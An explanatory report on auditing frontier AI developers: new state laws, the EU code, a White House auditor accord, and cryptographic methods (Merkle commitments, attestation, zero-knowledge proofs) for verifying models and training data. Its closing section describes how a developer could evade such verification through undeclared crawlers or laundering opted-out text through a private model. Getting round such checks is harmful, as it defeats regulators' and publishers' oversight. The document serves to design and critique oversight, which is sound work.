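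New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalties apply to false statements as well as missing reports. Brundage and colleagues find that the California and New York laws fully cover information security, only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and don't cover social harms.

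The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits signatories to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, to respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs, and not to get around technical barriers such as paywalls. The commitment also covers crawlers that others run on a signatory's behalf, which partly closes the contractor gap. But it applies only to crawling for training, so a fetcher that opens a page for a chatbot user can ignore robots.txt without breaching the commitment. Meta declined to sign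 the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A developer can't be fined just for breaking the code, but under the AI Act the European Commission can fine it for breaching its legal duties or giving the AI Office incorrect information. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, several hundred times the maximum for a single violation in California. The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, so it could ask for the crawl records that a publisher can't see, but it isn't obliged to examine every company's crawler.

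The White House accord has the nearest deadline. In September, six AI companies agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX committed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post.

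Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor hired in December may have no agreed standard to apply for the first month. The accord creates no legal requirements and sets no penalty, though President Trump called it morally binding, according to Mascellino. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor could still face action under the general law on deceptive statements.

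### Objections to compulsory audits

One argument for mandatory audits is that careless companies can opt out of voluntary ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that careful companies then take on the burden of being audited while the public remains exposed to the careless ones. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable. A legal requirement would let auditors report bad news without losing access, at least if the company couldn't replace them the following year.

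Critics doubt that the auditors would be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

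The November disagreement over the warning threshold is some evidence against complete capture, but it was mild, because METR still agreed that the risk was low. The objection is a good argument against relying on METR alone, but a weaker one against compulsory audits, which could stop a company from withdrawing access. It would take a further rule to stop the company from choosing and paying its auditor, and the Gujarat trial suggests that this rule would matter a great deal. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.

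Cost is a weak objection to audits for the companies these laws cover. For a developer at New York's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, and an AAL-3 audit at $5 million a year would cost 1%. The same audit could ruin a start-up, which is a reason to have a threshold. Some penalties are weak compared with these costs, since New York's largest fine for a first violation is about the price of one AAL-2 audit.

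The shortage of auditors is harder to dismiss. Six companies have to hire one by the end of December, and METR's team at Anthropic alone has six people. Many experts who understand the most advanced models also own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar these experts from leading audits of companies whose shares they own, but would let them work on narrow parts of those audits if they disclose their holdings. The EU code excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator, and Illinois waits until 2028, which gives firms time to train staff. A deadline of a few weeks makes companies more likely to hire whoever is available.

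Finally, a clean audit may reassure people more than it should. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious breach. If an AAL-1 audit would catch such a breach 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 15%. If an AAL-2 audit would catch it 80% of the time, a clean result lowers it to about 5%. The public would read "no serious problems found" in both cases. These detection rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Financial auditors have long struggled with the same problem, because many people believe an audit rules out fraud.

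A law could reduce the problem by requiring every published result to state its assurance level, the claims the auditor tested and the date or change after which it lapses. A publisher could then see whether the auditor had checked the company's crawler.

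## Proofs that do not reveal the data or the model

Auditors who inspect a developer's records have to see its secrets, and everyone else has to trust the auditors. Cryptography could let a developer prove some facts about its data and models to anyone while keeping both secret. Most of these methods start with a commitment, a short number that the developer publishes and can't later match to different data.

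### Committing to a set of documents

A developer can commit to its training data by hashing every document, then hashing the results together in pairs until one number is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the last number its root. Suppose four documents have the hashes 12, 35, 58 and 90 (real ones have more than 70 digits):

```
                 root R = H(P, Q)
                /                \
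        P = H(12, 35)        Q = H(58, 90)
         /       \             /       \
       12        35          58        90
```

The developer publishes R before training. Later a publisher asks whether the training set includes its article, whose hash is 35. The developer replies with the hashes 12 and Q. The publisher hashes 12 and 35 together to get P, hashes P and Q together, and compares the result with R. If they match, the article was in the set. The proof grows by one hash each time the set doubles, so for 2 billion documents it contains 31 hashes, about a kilobyte.

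Proving that an article is absent is harder. If its hash is 47 and the entries are unsorted, 47 could be anywhere, so the developer would have to reveal every entry. If the entries are sorted, the developer only has to prove that 35 and 58 are in the tree and next to each other, because 47 would have to come between them. This fails if the developer has put 47 out of order, such as after 90, so someone also has to check that the whole list is sorted. An auditor could do that from the hashes without reading any documents.

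Both proofs work only for exact copies. Changing one comma produces an unrelated hash, so a developer that stripped the menus from a web page before hashing it could truthfully prove that the publisher's version was absent. The developer and the publisher could agree on how to clean the text and hash every overlapping 50-word passage, which would catch most partial copies. A 1,000-word article would then need 951 entries instead of one, and paraphrases would still go undetected.

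### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A dishonest developer could also give a publisher one root and a regulator another. Public append-only logs make this harder. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates that browser makers adopted after failures like DigiNotar's. Each log stores its certificates in a Merkle tree, in order of arrival. If the tree above were such a log and gained two entries, 61 and 20, its new root would be the hash of R and H(61, 20). The operator can supply H(61, 20) to prove that the new tree contains the old one unchanged, so anyone who saved R can detect a deletion or an edit.

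An operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers need to compare the roots they receive. Because the entries are in order of arrival, the log can't provide a short proof that an entry is absent. The owner of a website therefore has to watch all the new entries to learn whether someone has obtained a false certificate in the website's name. An AI developer that put its dataset's root in a log would fix the date of its commitment, but the log wouldn't show whether the developer had used that dataset.

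### Attestation of the software on a server

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The server runs the software in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the operator can't read it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

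Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's commitment to publish every production version of the software and record it in an append-only log. A user's device sends data only to servers that attest to running a listed version. To run software that secretly stored requests, Apple would have to list that version publicly, or devices would not send data to the servers running it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out special access that would let its staff bypass the protections during an emergency.

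Publication helps only if someone examines the software. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers can run a release on a Mac, inspect it and check the log's consistency, but Apple has released source code for only some components. For the rest, researchers have to examine compiled programs, which is much slower.

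Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres, where it doesn't control the building or make the chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware there. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation based on at least two independent manufacturers, so a forger would need to defeat more than one. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

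*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes trusted execution environments as fast. Scale has been a bigger obstacle than speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that the technology didn't yet cover several graphics processors (GPUs) working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation of the technology that encrypts the links between GPUs and attests to the whole server. But training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs across many servers.

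The verifier has to trust the manufacturer's design and its signing keys. The operator also has physical access to the machine, which matters if the operator is the company under test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety benchmarks inside such hardware so that auditors don't need to see the weights. The paper cites BadRAM, an attack that works through a server's memory.

### Proving that a committed model wrote a reply

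A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret values behind it. To prove that a particular model wrote a reply, the developer commits to the weights and expresses the model's calculation as equations. Many of these equations contain very long sums, because language models mostly multiply large tables of numbers. A procedure called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum without adding up its terms.

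Suppose the developer says four secret terms add up to 10. The terms are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the values of f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y when x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The developer adds the formula's values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 7 = 10, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, for which 3 + 4x is 23. The developer sends f(5, y), which is 11 + y. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 11 + 12 = 23.
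3. The verifier picks a random y, say 8, for which 11 + y is 19. The developer uses its commitment to prove that f(5, 8) is 19.

A developer that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a false expression in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false expression would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. The developer would then have to send another false expression, and the commitment would expose it in the last step. A sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. Zero-knowledge versions also disguise the values the developer sends.

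Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. It would expose model substitutions that testers otherwise have to infer from a service's answers. The largest model tested with it is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the client receives a 6.5 MB commitment once, then a proof of about 18.8 MB for each 1,024-token request. Checking each proof takes about 17 seconds. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

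At that price, no large service would prove every reply. But if the developer recorded every reply and outsiders then picked one in 1,000 at random to be proved, the proofs would add about 7% to the cost. If 300 proofs in a row were valid, outsiders could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that less than about 1% of replies came from some other model.

FlashProve isn't ready for that use. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, points out that each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default, and that the system doesn't check the random choices a chatbot makes among likely words. The proof also concerns a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds differently from one run to the next. In two sets of text, that version's top choice differed from the usual model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. A developer would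 have to serve users the whole-number version, or the proof would describe a model they weren't using.

Solberg's own system checks every token of a reply, including the random choices. On one GPU, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. However, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. For now, it suits models whose weights are public.

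The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the checking program, but not the developer or a chip maker. The FlashProve team proved its protocol correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but Pogorelec notes that the proof doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match.

Checking a random part of the calculation takes much less computation than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the developer commit to all the intermediate values and then reveal a few chosen ones. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older zero-knowledge proof. However, each check reveals some of the weights and can miss a small change. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves the calculation for a sample of the model's layers, and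 has done so once for a model with 70 billion parameters.

### Audits of a secret model

The same mathematics can prove the result of a test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first chooses what to measure. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The auditor receives a score and a proof that the score came from the committed model, but doesn't see the weights.

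Liang and colleagues estimate that generating a proof for a 512-token test takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion, in addition to the time needed for a one-time commitment. They timed the separate operations on artificial data and added up the results, so a complete audit could take longer.

These proofs could help publishers that plant random marks in their text to detect whether a model was trained on it. A developer that keeps its model's token probabilities private could still prove the committed model's loss on the published mark and on 999 unused ones. At 131 seconds per mark, this would take about 36 hours on one GPU. The publisher would have to reveal its marks to the developer, so it would need new ones for the next model.

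*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets auditors ask about the training data too. The developer commits to the data and the weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and then answers any question that can be written as a calculation. An auditor could ask whether any document shares more than a tenth of its passages with a certain novel, which would catch near copies that a simple hash misses. The obstacle is how long the proof of training takes. Liang and colleagues report that it took 328 seconds per training step for an image model with 3.5 million parameters, and a large language model has thousands of times as many.

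### Proving which data produced a model

The most direct way to check a declared dataset is to repeat the training and compare the resulting weights, but for a large model that could cost many millions of dollars. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes using the copies of the weights that developers already save during training. These copies divide the run into segments, and a verifier can look for signs of cheating without repeating the whole run. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) objects that the developer has to show the verifier the data, weights and code it wanted to protect.

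Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the data and the model secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves for each training step that the examples came from a committed dataset and that the update followed the declared method. Xia and colleagues report that a similar system needed 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving a 10,000-step run that takes about 40 minutes would take about a month. Even these systems cover only a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small add-on to the model.

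*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces the computation needed by giving up some certainty. A program running alongside the training records a fingerprint of the data and weights at every step and repeats a random 1% of the steps to check them. This added at most 19% to the training time of a model with 2 billion parameters. If a developer falsified 300 steps, the program would have about a 95% chance of repeating at least one of them. If the developer slipped a single article into one step, the chance of repeating that step would be 1%, so the method suits a publisher with a large archive better than a freelance writer.

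The verifier also needs the final weights to look for undeclared additions, and the training data to run the full set of checks, so the method keeps less secret than a zero-knowledge proof. The checking program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it, but that assumption is a weaker basis for trust than a mathematical proof.

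| Method | What the verifier receives | What the verifier must trust | Measured cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A signed report on the software | The chip maker, and whoever inspected the software | Fast, by Xia and colleagues' account | Apple's cloud models, of unstated size |
| Proof of a reply (FlashProve) | A commitment and a proof | The mathematics and the checking program | About 72 times the GPU time | 400 billion parameters |
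| Proof of a test score (zkLLMPoT) | A score and a proof | The mathematics and the checking program | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | 13 billion, from separate operations |
| Proof of training data (Training Witnesses) | A training record and the weights, sometimes the data | A program on the developer's machines | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion |

No one has yet proved cryptographically how a leading model was trained. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say they think a working prototype could exist in about three years and would add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Before training, the developer would publish cryptographic fingerprints that commit it to its data and starting weights. It would also commit to intermediate results during training and later prove that randomly chosen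 steps were computed correctly. Because a developer could produce consistent commitments for a training run that never happened, auditors would also attach devices to the cables between machines to record the real traffic. The proposal doesn't yet cover models that use only some of their parameters at a time, such as Llama 4 Maverick.

### Systems that the developer doesn't declare

All of these proofs cover only the systems and data that the developer declares, so they do not rule out another crawler, dataset or model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer that trains first on privately scraped text and then on the approved dataset, but proves only the second stage. A verifier can prevent this by requiring the starting weights to come from a public random seed.

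An indirect version is harder to stop. A developer could train a private model on news articles whose publishers had opted out, have it write a million summaries, and declare those summaries as the training data for its public model. Every proof would be valid and the articles would be absent from the tree, but the public model would still have learned information from them. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove where both the summaries and the private model's training data came from.

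Claims about crawlers are harder to check, because a tree of training documents doesn't record who fetched each one. If a crawler collected barred pages only for a search index, those pages would never enter the tree. Signed web requests don't help either, since a developer can leave a request unsigned. Even the devices on the cables would miss a second group of machines rented elsewhere, though auditors with inside access might find those machines in the company's bills.

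Apple's system avoids much of this problem because the user's phone holds the data and won't send it to a server that fails the check, so an undeclared Apple server would receive nothing. A publisher can't withhold its articles in this way if anyone can read them.
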